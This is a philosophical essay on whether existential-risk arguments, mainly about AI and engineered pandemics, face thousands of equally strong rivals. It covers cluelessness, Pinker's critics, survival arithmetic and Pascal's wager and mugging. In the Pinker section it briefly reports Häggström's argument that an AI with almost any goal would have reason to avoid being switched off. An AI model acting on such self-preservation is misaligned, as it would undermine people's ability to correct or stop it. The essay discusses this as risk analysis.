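# Existential risk arguments and the alternatives nobody produces

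## The dispute and the ideas behind it

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Researchers who study such dangers worry most about artificial intelligence and engineered pandemics. Critics often object that the case for any one of these risks is speculative, and that somebody could make an equally good case for thousands of others. The usual reply is that nobody ever produces those other cases. Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on these questions, made that reply in a few lines on an internet forum in 2019, and the short argument that followed covers most of what the two sides still disagree about.

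### The exchange of August and September 2019

The Effective Altruism Forum is the discussion site of a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. On 14 August 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, invited questions there. In the thread, MacAskill's *Ask Me Anything!* (2019), a reader, Ben Snodin, asked for the best argument against strong longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter more than anything else about them.

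MacAskill answered on 29 August that his own candidate was "cluelessness-ish worries". He wrote that for any particular action, there are thousands of considerations or scenarios suggesting it is good and thousands suggesting it is bad. The standard advice is to weigh them all and choose the action with the best expected outcome. MacAskill wondered whether people's degrees of belief are fine-grained enough for that. He suggested that a person might have principled grounds for trusting an action's short-run benefits while declining to count its more speculative effects as either good or bad.

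Shulman replied on 4 September that people often exaggerate this type of problem. For example, they say that a proposed risk has arguments in its favour, but that one could make arguments for thousands of other things. He wrote that these thousands of other candidates "are never produced and could not be produced" in a form that looks comparable. He argued that anyone who seriously tries to catalogue the serious candidates "at reasonable granularity" ends up with a far more manageable number than the critics first suggested. In his view, people invoke cluelessness instead of doing the search, or even a representative part of it.

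Milan Griffes, who had written a series of essays on cluelessness, took the other side on 9 September. Griffes wrote that it is easy to tell a story in which a well-intentioned action has bad long-run consequences, as much science fiction does. One example was a proposal to cool the planet by spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. Public work on the idea might lead to a treaty governing its use, or it might alert a reckless government to a cheap technique it had never considered. Griffes conceded that such stories are not always plausible, but added that people usually judge plausibility by intuition. Griffes also conceded that telling such stories differs from compiling a full catalogue of them, which Griffes thought no one could do because there are too many possibilities.

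MacAskill replied on 13 September that Shulman might have misunderstood him. He had meant the reasons for and against a single action, such as an imaginary job-seeker joining an AI safety team, rather than a comparison between AI and other causes that a longtermist might take up. He agreed with Shulman that plausible rivals to AI and biological risk were "thin on the ground". Half an hour later Shulman answered that the rival risks had only been an example of a wider habit of declaring a space vast without searching it. He would say the same about the job-seeker, who does not face thousands upon thousands of distinct considerations of similar weight either.

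### Existential risk, longtermism and expected value

The usual definition of existential risk, from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), is a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or will permanently and drastically lose its chance of developing in a desirable way. The word "prematurely" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct eventually, if only when the universe runs down, and an ending as late as physics allows would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions.

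Whether a disaster is existential depends on whether the loss is permanent, not just on how many people die. In the 2019 thread, MacAskill imagined a sceptic considering a disaster that kills 99.9% of the world's population. About 7 million people would remain, roughly as many as lived before the invention of farming, and they would inherit knowledge, metals and technology that hunter-gatherers never had. If their descendants rebuilt civilisation and flourished, the disaster would be the worst event in history but would not be existential. It would be existential if something permanently prevented recovery. Anybody who proposes a new existential risk therefore has to explain why the loss would be permanent as well as why it would happen.

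Longtermism comes in several strengths. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe the general view as a particular concern that the far future should go well, where the far future might begin a hundred years from now. Their strong version is that, in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. A foundation that accepted this and had to choose between malaria nets and pandemic preparedness would compare them mainly by their effects on people living more than a century from now.

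Comparisons of this kind normally rely on expected value. To find the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Greaves and MacAskill take it that malaria nets save a life for around $4,000, so that $1 billion would save about 250,000 people. They also suggest, as a lower bound, a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. A typical low estimate of the expected number of future lives, according to Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, is 10<sup>16</sup>. If the catastrophe would cost all of those lives, the spending on AI saves

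10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup> = 10<sup>11</sup>

lives in expectation. That is a hundred billion, or 400,000 times the figure for nets.

The calculation omits the chance that the same $1 billion makes a catastrophe more likely, say by speeding up the technology it was supposed to make safe. If that chance were also 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit would be zero, and if it were slightly higher, the spending would do enormous expected harm. Greaves and MacAskill expect safety work to do more good than harm, because they think it overly pessimistic to insist that it is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. But the size of the future also multiplies any errors in the estimate, which is why MacAskill could regard thousands of unweighed considerations as a threat to the whole view.

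### Credence and cluelessness

The probabilities in such sums are credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves gives the simplest case. Someone is about to flip a coin, and you know nothing about whether the coin is fair or how the person will flip it. A credence of ½ in heads seems the only reasonable one, since any other number would favour one side for no reason.

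The same rule fails in Greaves's next example, which asks how likely it is that the book someone is about to take from a shelf is red, when you know only that each book has a cover of a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", even-handedness gives ½. If they are the n possible colours, it gives 1/n. Here one can perhaps see on reflection that neither division is natural. The example also explains why Shulman added "at reasonable granularity" to his remark about cataloguing. A person can list engineered pandemics as one existential risk, or list a separate risk for every virus that somebody might modify, and reach the hundreds without having thought of anything new. Shulman did not say which granularity is reasonable, and without some answer neither "thousands" nor "manageable" means very much.

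Cluelessness means having no justified view on whether an action does more good than harm once all its effects are counted. Greaves illustrates it with a person who stops on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause delays both of them, and then other people, by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. All that child's actions and their consequences then depend on the decision to stop. Those consequences are almost certainly larger than the benefit to the old lady, and nobody can predict them.

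Greaves shows that so many stray effects do not simply cancel out. If an action has n independent effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the expected size of the total, ignoring its sign, grows with the square root of n, so four times as many effects double the expected imbalance. The helper can still compare the expected value of stopping and walking on. For every story in which stopping leads to the better child and walking on leads to the worse one, there is a mirror-image story with the children exchanged, and no reason to believe either more than the other. The two stories therefore receive equal credence and their contributions to expected value sum to zero, which leaves the foreseeable benefit to the old lady as the reason to stop.

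Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless. Complex cluelessness arises when the considerations have no equal and opposite counterparts. A treaty on stratospheric aerosols and a reckless government's discovery of them are different events with different causes, and a person who has some reason to expect each cannot assign them equal credence merely because one is good and the other bad. MacAskill's thousands of considerations can trouble a longtermist only if they are of this complex kind. An effect for which nobody can offer any reason, in either direction, therefore doesn't count, because it is a case of simple cluelessness like that of the old lady.

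### Rival risks and considerations about one action

Critics of existential-risk work tend to say "thousands" without saying thousands of what. They may mean that thousands of other dangers deserve as much attention as AI or engineered pandemics. Or they may mean that thousands of reasons bear on whether a particular action against one danger will do good or harm. MacAskill made the claim about actions in response to a question from Snodin. Shulman illustrated his reply with the claim about dangers, and he and MacAskill noticed the difference only after nine days and another round of comments.

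Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose AI were the only existential risk. A donor might still be unable to tell whether a grant to an AI laboratory's safety team reduces the risk or increases it by making the laboratory's products easier to sell. Now suppose there were thousands of equally well-supported existential risks, each with an obvious and harmless remedy. The donor would not know which risk to address first, but would do good by addressing any of them.

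Many comparable dangers would weaken the case for giving AI and biological risk a special place in longtermist spending, and would raise the suspicion that arguments of this type are too easy to produce to be worth much. Work on any one danger could still be useful. Many comparable considerations would not change the ranking of dangers, but would make it unclear whether trying to reduce any of them has positive expected value.

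By 13 September, there was little dispute left about rival dangers. MacAskill's concession has some weight because he was no alarmist. Earlier in the same thread, he had reported cutting his estimate of total existential risk this century from about 20% to less than 1%, but a person can think the dangers improbable and still see few others of similar standing.

But his concession covered more than dangers. He spoke of longtermist rivals, which include any other way of improving the far future. Greaves and Tarsney later looked for such rivals. They observe that the standard case for longtermism depends on a small set of risks, mostly from advanced technology, and they ask what else might do as much good. Their list includes indirect ways of reducing the same risks, patient philanthropy (investing money now to spend it much later), faster economic growth, space settlement, and better moral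 values and institutions. They call this list "somewhat longer" than one limited to targeted work on technological risks. The headings are broad and could be divided into more entries, but the result is closer to Shulman's picture than to a list of thousands.

The claim about considerations remained unresolved. Shulman asserted that the job-seeker's list would also be short, and MacAskill did not reply. Two years later, Greaves and MacAskill still counted the proper treatment of cluelessness among the weakest points in the case for strong longtermism.

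### "Never produced" and "could not be produced"

Shulman wrote on 4 September that nobody had produced the rival risks and that nobody could. The first claim is fairly easy to check, because a critic who believes in thousands of comparable dangers can list some. No one in the 2019 thread did. Griffes gave examples, but they concerned the side effects of particular actions.

Shulman's claim about what people could produce covers arguments that nobody has written down yet, including ones that would need knowledge nobody yet has. It can be read as saying that no one could produce thousands of candidates whose arguments and evidence match those for AI or engineered pandemics. If it meant that no one could think up thousands of stories about the end of the world, it would be plainly false, and Griffes's remark about science fiction would be enough to refute it. Even on the more careful reading,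 Shulman offered no standard for a match. Deciding whether a candidate is "in the same ballpark" relies on intuition, much like the judgements of plausibility that Griffes mentioned.

He gave two kinds of support. The first was his experience with people who told him that there must be thousands of similarly plausible risks. That experience is weaker evidence than it looks because, if critics invoke cluelessness instead of searching, as he complained, they will produce no examples whether or not any exist. The second was that serious attempts at a catalogue yield a manageable list. This is better evidence because somebody has at least looked, but how much better depends on who looked, for how long, and whether they would have recognised a strange candidate.

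Another kind of support would be a reason to expect few candidates before the search begins. Greaves and Tarsney supply part of such a reason. They argue that most attempts to influence the far future look hopeless because effects become harder to predict the further ahead one looks, whereas extinction and similar catastrophes have a clear mechanism that locks the outcome in. If a serious candidate needs such a mechanism, most of the disasters a novelist could invent are ruled out. But the requirement doesn't determine how many remain, and Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether there are few or very many ways to greatly improve the far future.

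## The argument that any existential risk has thousands of equals

In MacAskill's thread, Shulman neither named nor quoted the people who had told him about thousands of similarly plausible risks. Here is a full version of what they seem to have had in mind, with A standing for any proposed existential risk:

1. The case for A consists of arguments of a certain kind and strength.
2. People could make cases of the same kind, and just as strong, for thousands of other risks.
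3. Nobody can believe all of those cases, or act on all of them.
4. The case for A therefore gives little reason to act on A.

The parity argument says that any given existential risk is on a par with thousands of others, so we have little reason to act on it. People who argue that an engineered pandemic is an existential risk usually describe a mechanism, which some experts find plausible, by which this unprecedented danger could end humanity or ruin its prospects. "Little reason to act" can mean several things, and a critic needs different premises for each.

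### What the argument could establish

A critic may conclude that this way of arguing is unreliable. If a clever person can build an equally good case for almost anything, then a good case for A is weak evidence that A is dangerous. This objection depends on how often harmless candidates have a case as good as A's, not on limits on money and time. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 is a real danger, and that every real danger has a good case behind it. If one harmless candidate in ten has one too, a candidate with a good case has about a 1% chance of being real. If only one harmless candidate in 1,000 does, the chance is about 50%. A critic therefore doesn't need thousands of rivals to make this point. Showing that several of a few dozen fairly chosen harmless candidates have a case as good as A's would be enough. *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, a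 post on the discussion site The Motte, raises a related concern about which arguments people happen to discover and pass on, without counting rivals.

Other critics worry that we would spread our attention too thin. They can fully accept the case for A, but their objection holds only if attention is limited, other risks deserve a share of it, and one response can't address many risks at once. But if a thousand dangers each had a real 1% chance of destroying us, the sensible reaction would be alarm and a much larger budget. Even if we split $1 billion equally among them, A would get $1 million, and we couldn't spend the other $999 million on dangers that nobody has described.

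The reasons to work on different risks cancel out only if working against one catastrophe makes another more likely, by enough to wipe out the benefit. Otherwise, work on one risk can do good however many others there are. The many-gods objection to Pascal's wager relies on this kind of conflict, since it imagines gods who reward opposite conduct. The four steps above don't establish any such conflict among the thousands of risks, so a critic who wants to conclude that the reasons cancel out has to add a premise about what particular actions do.

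### Pinker and the finite budget of worry

The psychologist Steven Pinker came close to making the parity argument in a 2018 essay for *The Globe and Mail*, adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He complained that the list of existential menaces had "ballooned". Besides the older fears of overpopulation, resource shortages, pollution and nuclear war, it now included nanobots that engulf us, AI that turns us into raw materials and teenagers who brew a lethal virus in their bedrooms. In a 2003 book, the astrophysicist Martin Rees had described about a dozen dangers, including a particle collider that creates a black hole.

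Pinker thought the growing list did harm. Humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", he wrote, and adding exotic scenarios to climate change and nuclear war makes those two seem less urgent. People judge probability partly by how easily they can picture an event, so they may come to fear a real hazard no more than the plot of a film. He added that false alarms can be catastrophic too. In his account, fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s.

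Pinker's main example of a false alarm among experts is the Y2K bug. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and in the 1990s specialists warned that these programs would fail at the end of 1999, stopping lifts, emptying bank accounts and perhaps launching missiles. The world spent $100 billion on reprogramming. Very little went wrong, and Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses that had not prepared had no problems either. He grants that one panic does not make every warning false.

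The essay therefore contains the complaint about attention and part of the complaint about unreliable arguments. But Pinker never claims that thousands of risks are equally well supported, and his worry that exotic threats dilute attention to genuine ones assumes that some threats are better supported than others. He calls climate change and nuclear war "unmistakable" and compares the fear of AI to the fear of Y2K. The essay mentions about twenty ways the world might end, on a generous count that includes the eventual death of the sun. Pinker also rejects AI risk for reasons that apply only to AI. He argues that a designed intelligence need not want to dominate anyone, and that people clever enough to build an all-powerful system would not be stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it.

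In *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, Freitas-Groff (2018) agreed that resources are limited but thought the point begged the question. People should spend money on AI risk if and only if the risk is serious, and limited resources don't show whether it is. Freitas-Groff also thought the arms-race example fit poorly, since Pinker regards nuclear weapons as a serious problem and presumably doesn't want people to stop discussing them just because one kind of discussion once made matters worse.

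Olle Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, was much angrier, mostly about AI. He recalled explaining on a 2017 panel in Brussels the difference between an AI's final goals and the goals it adopts as means. An AI with almost any final goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if it has no lust for power, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. According to Häggström, Pinker made the error anyway a few minutes later.

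Häggström wrote mainly to recommend a new *Salon* essay by Émile Torres, who also studies existential risk. The essay presented, for general readers, some themes of a longer rebuttal that Torres had written the year before. Pinker replied in an email, which appeared in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). He opened by remarking that Torres was trying to make a career out of warning people about AI. That might be a reason to check Torres's arguments carefully, but it doesn't answer them. The dispute was about whether Pinker had understood the case for one existential risk, and nobody in it was arguing about whether that risk had thousands of rivals.

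### Does one worry displace another?

Pinker's finite budget is partly a psychological claim, and researchers have tested versions of it. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020. They found little sign that the pandemic had reduced concern about climate change, which people still ranked as the bigger threat. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (2025), a review, cites contrary evidence that people discussed climate change less online during the pandemic and worried about it less during armed conflicts, and calls the overall record mixed.

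Critics in the debate about AI often make a similar claim, that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes a newspaper report in which critics accuse people worried about AI of obsessing over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". This is closer than anything in Pinker to the claim that any existential risk has thousands of equals, although "many others" need not mean thousands, or others with an equally good case.

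In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the distraction argument into premises, none of which concerns the number of rival risks. The argument lists supposed effects of talk about existential risk, such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives, and infers that these draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt the inference. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development then caused the fear. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

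Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on readers directly. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. This is fairly strong evidence against a simple trade-off between the two worries. It is weaker evidence about Pinker's long list, because the experiments didn't show participants dozens of dangers at once. Funding, expertise and the attention of regulators are also more obviously limited than worry, and the result leaves open what happens to them, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

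### The forecast of an alien landing

The other published argument like this one comes from two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They observe that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about alien invasions. They then ask what readers would do if the two of them announced an 80% probability that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Readers would want to see the evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that people in the AI debate have forgotten to ask for it when given a probability of extinction.

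The comparison concerns only numbers, and the imaginary forecast of an alien landing comes with no reasons. A parity argument would need a case for an alien landing as good as the existing case for AI risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to make one. Later in the essay, they use aliens to make a different point. If a forecaster with an excellent record on elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, the record should not persuade anyone, because skill at predicting elections probably does not carry over to aliens.

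Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is a narrower version of the complaint about unreliable arguments. They accept academic forecasts of AI risk and object only to governments relying on the numbers, above all to justify restrictions on AI development. They also accept that scientists can estimate the existential risk from asteroids. One reader replied beneath the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk from AI, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that such restrictions are unnecessary.

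### How many large risks fit into a century

Since neither essay supplies the thousands, it is worth asking what would follow if they existed. Suppose there are N independent existential risks, each with probability p of striking this century. Humanity escapes all of them with probability (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>.

With a thousand risks of 1% each, the total risk is 99.996%, and the chance of getting through the century is about 1 in 23,000. Just 69 such risks bring the total to 50%, and 22 bring it to about 20%. The table also shows how large each risk can be if somebody accepts a given total.

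| Number of equal, independent risks | Total if each is 1% | Size of each if the total is 20% | Size of each if the total is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2.2% | 0.10% |
| 22 | 19.8% | 1.0% | 0.046% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.22% | 0.010% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.022% | 0.0010% |

Hardly anyone believes the figure at the bottom of the second column, least of all people who think the dangers are exaggerated. Even the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in *The Precipice* that humanity is living through a uniquely dangerous period, puts the total existential risk for the next century at one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. If the risks are independent, that leaves room for about seven others of 1% each.

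Anyone who accepts a modest total risk must therefore conclude either that few candidates are comparable to A, as Shulman said, or that many are and each is much less probable than A's advocates claim. Nobody can coherently believe that A has a 1% chance of destroying us, that a thousand independent risks are just as likely, and that we will probably be fine.

One of two ways to resist this argument is to deny that the risks are independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the world's institutions are competent enough to prevent all thousand catastrophes, and a 20% chance that they are not, in which case each catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening. Each risk still has an overall probability of 1%, but the chance that at least one happens is now only about 20%. This is consistent, but it requires one shared condition to control a thousand different dangers almost completely, and anyone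 who believed that would have an excellent reason to work on that condition.

The other response is to deny that equally good arguments deserve equal credence. Two cases can be equally well made even though one starts from something far less likely, as a story about hostile aliens does. That is true, but it counts against the parity argument. If hostile aliens are much less likely to begin with, the case for them is weaker overall than the case for a pandemic, so it is not one of A's equals.

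### Many small risks, and how to show that they are small

A critic can choose the second option, since the complaint was always that people make too much of A. If A has 999 equals and the total is 20%, the probability of A falls from 1% to about 0.02%. The advocate's estimate was then about 45 times too high, so the arithmetic seems to support the critic.

But the total is still 20%. Dividing the risk among more causes doesn't make humanity any safer, so a critic who thinks people should worry less also has to show that the total is small. If it isn't, the natural response is to look for measures that work against many of the causes at once. In the 2019 thread, MacAskill named preventing war and improving governance as broad measures that become more competitive when the risk from AI is lower. He also thought that whether the AI risk was 1% or 20% hardly mattered for society as a whole,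 because people were doing far too little about it in either case.

A critic also cannot make a risk small by dividing it into parts. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post about when people may ignore small probabilities, gives the example of crossing a road without looking. On its rough figures for Britain, doing so once carries about 8 chances in a million of a serious injury. Someone who did it every day for 80 years would run a risk of about one in five. Similarly, listing engineered pandemics virus by virus could turn a 1% risk into a thousand risks of about 0.001%. Each would look negligible, but the reason to improve disease surveillance would be just as strong.

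The critic therefore needs evidence about how large each risk is. There is plenty for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Scientists also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. Pinker mentions that a typical mammalian species lasts around a million years, or 10,000 centuries. That suggests a risk of roughly 0.01% per century from all natural causes together. The second option looks right here, because supervolcanoes, gamma-ray bursts, wandering black holes and many other natural dangers are real but very unlikely to cause extinction. The same record is little evidence about dangers that other mammals never faced, such as an engineered virus.

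For new technology, the critic has to argue about the particular case, as MacAskill did in defending his total of less than 1%. He expected AI to advance gradually, as automation has for centuries, and new technologies to be safe by default because people badly want not to die. As an example, he imagined the arms manufacturer BAE Systems building a bomb that, according to public warnings, might kill everyone in the company. He put the chance that it would kill them all below 1%, and probably below 0.1%. A reader objected that this covers only harms most people already want to avoid, and not, for example, a slow corruption of humanity's values. Whoever is right, MacAskill's reasons don't depend on how many other risks are as plausible as AI.

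Track records will not settle how large the probability is. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, and the second does the same but never gives a figure below 1%. To be 95% confident that the first would score better, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring method, or about a trillion under another. Somebody who rates every remote danger at 1% could therefore have a superb record. This weakens the case for the advocate's figure of 1%, but it doesn't support replacing it with 0.001%.

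The computer scientist Nick Szabo thought that poor evidence gave sceptics a stronger argument than this. In an essay on what he called Pascal's scams, reposted in Climateer Invest's *Probability* (2013), he wrote that nobody working from poor evidence can tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from one in a billion. He added that further evidence is at least as likely to divide such an estimate by some large factor as to multiply it by that factor, and probably more likely. Suppose the estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the factor is ten. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, the average of the two results would be about 5 in 1,000, and the estimate should already have been that high. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 makes sense only if a fall is ten times as likely as a rise. So a person can expect further evidence to lower most estimates of speculative risks and still have no reason to lower them beforehand.

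Szabo also denied that proposing "quasi-plausible catastrophic scenarios" puts the burden of proof on sceptics, in a comment that readers of the forum LessWrong discussed in 2012 under *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*. This is fair to a sceptic who only declines to accept the figure of 1%. But a critic who says that the true figure is 0.001% is also making a claim that needs support. If the support is that A has a thousand equals, someone must show that they exist. The equals are unnecessary if there is enough evidence about A itself, as with asteroids.

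A critic who shows that A is very improbable may still have to answer an argument from expected value. If A has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk, the spending lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. With 10<sup>16</sup> future lives at stake, that is still a billion lives in expectation, or 4,000 times what the same money would save through malaria nets. People who worry about AI usually reject this style of reasoning. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points out that they give figures like 10% or 20%, which are ordinary probabilities that everyone acts on. If the critic is right that A is this improbable, they can no longer rely on such figures, and anyone who still wants to spend the billion dollars has to defend staking it on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

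## The same dispute over Pascal's wager

Philosophers have argued about tiny chances of enormous benefits since the seventeenth century, and the best-known objection to such bets also relies on alternatives that hardly anyone takes seriously. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that a sensible person would still bet on God, because believers gain an eternity of happiness if God exists and lose at most some earthly pleasures if he does not.

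The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets this out as a calculation of expected value. Let p be the probability that God exists. Let f<sub>1</sub> be the value of believing when there is no God, and let f<sub>2</sub> and f<sub>3</sub> be the values of not believing when there is a God and when there isn't. All three are finite. Then

value of believing = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f<sub>1</sub> = ∞

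value of not believing = p × f<sub>2</sub> + (1 − p) × f<sub>3</sub>, which is finite.

In Pascal's wager, believing in God has the higher expected value however small the probability that God exists, provided it is above zero. Pascal therefore only needs the reader to admit that God might exist, and doesn't need evidence for God.

### From Diderot's imam to a god for every number

Denis Diderot replied in 1746 that an imam could reason just as well this way. The calculation works for any religion that promises eternal happiness to its followers, and nobody can follow all of them. In 1982 J. L. Mackie extended the list to the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Kali and Odin.

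These are all gods that people have worshipped, so a defender of Pascal can answer that we should at least believe in some god. Critics replied by inventing gods. Michael Martin described a "Professor's God", who rewards people for staying sceptical when they lack evidence and punishes those who come to believe out of self-interest. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan mentions a similar god from an 1898 essay by Leslie Stephen. If such a god is possible, unbelief also has infinite expected value.

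In 1966 James Cargile showed how easy it is to keep adding alternatives. For each real number x, he imagined a god who prefers contemplating x to any other activity. Shulman's complaint that nobody produces the alternatives doesn't apply to Cargile, who produced infinitely many. But these gods differ only in a number, much as the entries in a virus-by-virus list of pandemics differ only in the virus. A person who gives the whole family of gods a credence of one in a billion has no reason to raise it when Cargile names another member.

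### Do invented gods count for less?

Most defenders of the wager reply that the invented gods are far less probable than the God of Christianity. Jeff Jordan dismisses the outlandish ones because they have no backing in tradition. William Lycan and George Schlesinger appeal to simplicity. Scientists prefer the simplest theory when several fit the data equally well, and Lycan and Schlesinger think an absolutely perfect being is the simplest god because the other traditional attributes follow from perfection. If a god loved one number above all others, we would also need to explain why it loved that number.

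Both replies have critics. Armour-Garb argues in *Betting on God* (1999) that simplicity will not solve the problem. Paul Saka, who wrote the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, finds it hard to tell the appeal to tradition from prejudice. Some defenders say that Pascal's readers could choose only between Catholicism and unbelief, but Saka points out that educated people in seventeenth-century France knew about Islam, Protestantism and the pagan religions of Greece and Rome. Tradition also supports too many gods. A more recent article, *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends*, argues that some people facing the wager may blamelessly ignore every religion except one. It accepts that Jews and Muslims could then wager on their own religions just as Christians do, which was Diderot's objection.

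A better reason to give invented gods less credence is that a philosopher who needs a counterexample will make up a god whether or not such a god exists, so the description is no evidence for it. A religion at least has testimony behind it, however poor. Similarly, a danger that a critic makes up to show how easy it is to invent one comes with no evidence, while a danger that someone proposes because of a laboratory accident or an odd experimental result comes with some.

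The wager's critics have a strong reply, which is that lower credence makes no difference. If the Christian God has a probability of 10% and the Professor's God one in a trillion, multiplying either number by infinity still gives infinity. Pascal cannot object that the Professor's God is too improbable to matter, because he told the atheist that any probability above zero is enough.

Duncan thinks this rejoinder proves too much. He imagines an urn with a million marbles, all black except one, which is white. A ticket called SAFE BET wins if someone draws a black marble, and a ticket called LONG SHOT wins if someone draws the white one. If the prize were a million dollars, everybody would choose SAFE BET. If the prize is infinite happiness, both tickets have infinite expected value, so the theory ranks them equally, although SAFE BET is obviously still better. Infinite value causes this problem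 even without rival gods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who ignores the wager and has a hamburger instead. That person might still end up a believer, so having the hamburger also has infinite expected value.

Schlesinger proposes that people who face several infinite prospects should choose the likeliest. Duncan prefers to replace infinity with a finite number H, as large as one likes. SAFE BET is then 999,999 times as good as LONG SHOT. Let p<sub>c</sub> be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, p<sub>s</sub> the probability of one who saves only sceptics, and f the earthly cost of believing. Belief is the better bet when

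p<sub>c</sub> − p<sub>s</sub> > f / H.

Since H is enormous, the right-hand side is practically zero, so the more probable god is the better bet. On this version, an invented god's lower credence is enough reason not to bet on it, even if the difference is tiny.

Duncan still thinks that the wager fails, because he doubts that anyone can tell which god is more probable. Scripture supports the Christian one, though in his view very weakly. But he argues that a god who withheld the evidence and then saved only believers would be even more unjust than one who withheld it and saved those who respected its absence. He puts both probabilities at a small fraction of 1% at most and says that nobody can weigh the two considerations finely enough to rank the probabilities. Greaves would call this complex cluelessness, since the reasons on the two sides are of different kinds. Duncan has also given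 an argument for his rival god, so it is no longer a mere possibility. A Christian who finds the scriptures more convincing can dispute his conclusion, but would need to offer the kind of evidence that Pascal hoped to do without.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky removed infinity from the problem. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to kill a number of people so large that nobody could write it out in ordinary digits. The threat is absurd, but the number grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected number of deaths remains enormous.

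The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the threat into a promise. In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic with 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. If Pascal gives this a chance of one in 10 quadrillion, handing over the wallet is worth

10<sup>18</sup> × 10<sup>−16</sup> = 100

happy days in expectation, which is a good price for a wallet.

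The natural reply is to imagine an equally unlikely promise in the other direction, such as another magician who will give Pascal the same reward for keeping his wallet. Yudkowsky accepted this kind of answer to the original wager, because one infinity is as large as another. He did not think it worked for the mugging, where the probabilities would have to match almost exactly. Suppose Pascal would lose one happy day by giving up his wallet, and the promised reward is 10<sup>18</sup> happy days. He should hand it over if the mugger's promise is more probable than the opposite one by more than 10<sup>−18</sup>.

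Readers of Yudkowsky's post disagreed about whether the mugger's claim is even slightly more likely than its opposite. One asked why refusing to pay should make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance. A third pointed out that this rule no longer applies to someone who has told an outrageous lie for profit.

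Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, side with the doubters. Their "many muggers" reply is that the mugger's offer draws attention to one remote possibility and away from its counterparts. Once Pascal notices that some passer-by might reward him for refusing, he has no reason to expect more from paying than from walking away. They add that a being with such powers would have little need for Pascal's money, so the request is evidence against the story. They claim only that Pascal has no reason to favour either side, not that the probabilities are objectively equal. That makes the mugging a case of simple cluelessness, like the unforeseeable effects of helping an old lady across the road. The reply is persuasive, but any good reason to trust the mugger slightly more would restore the case for paying.

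Hiller and Hasan don't let Pascal ignore every small probability. A single car journey has a very small chance of making the climate worse in a way that matters and an even smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel. They also consider the danger that the mugger will knock Pascal out. One could divide this danger into trillions of tiny ones by specifying the exact moment of the blow. But Pascal lowers every one of them by stepping back, without making any matching set of blows more likely.

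### Gods and dangers in one table

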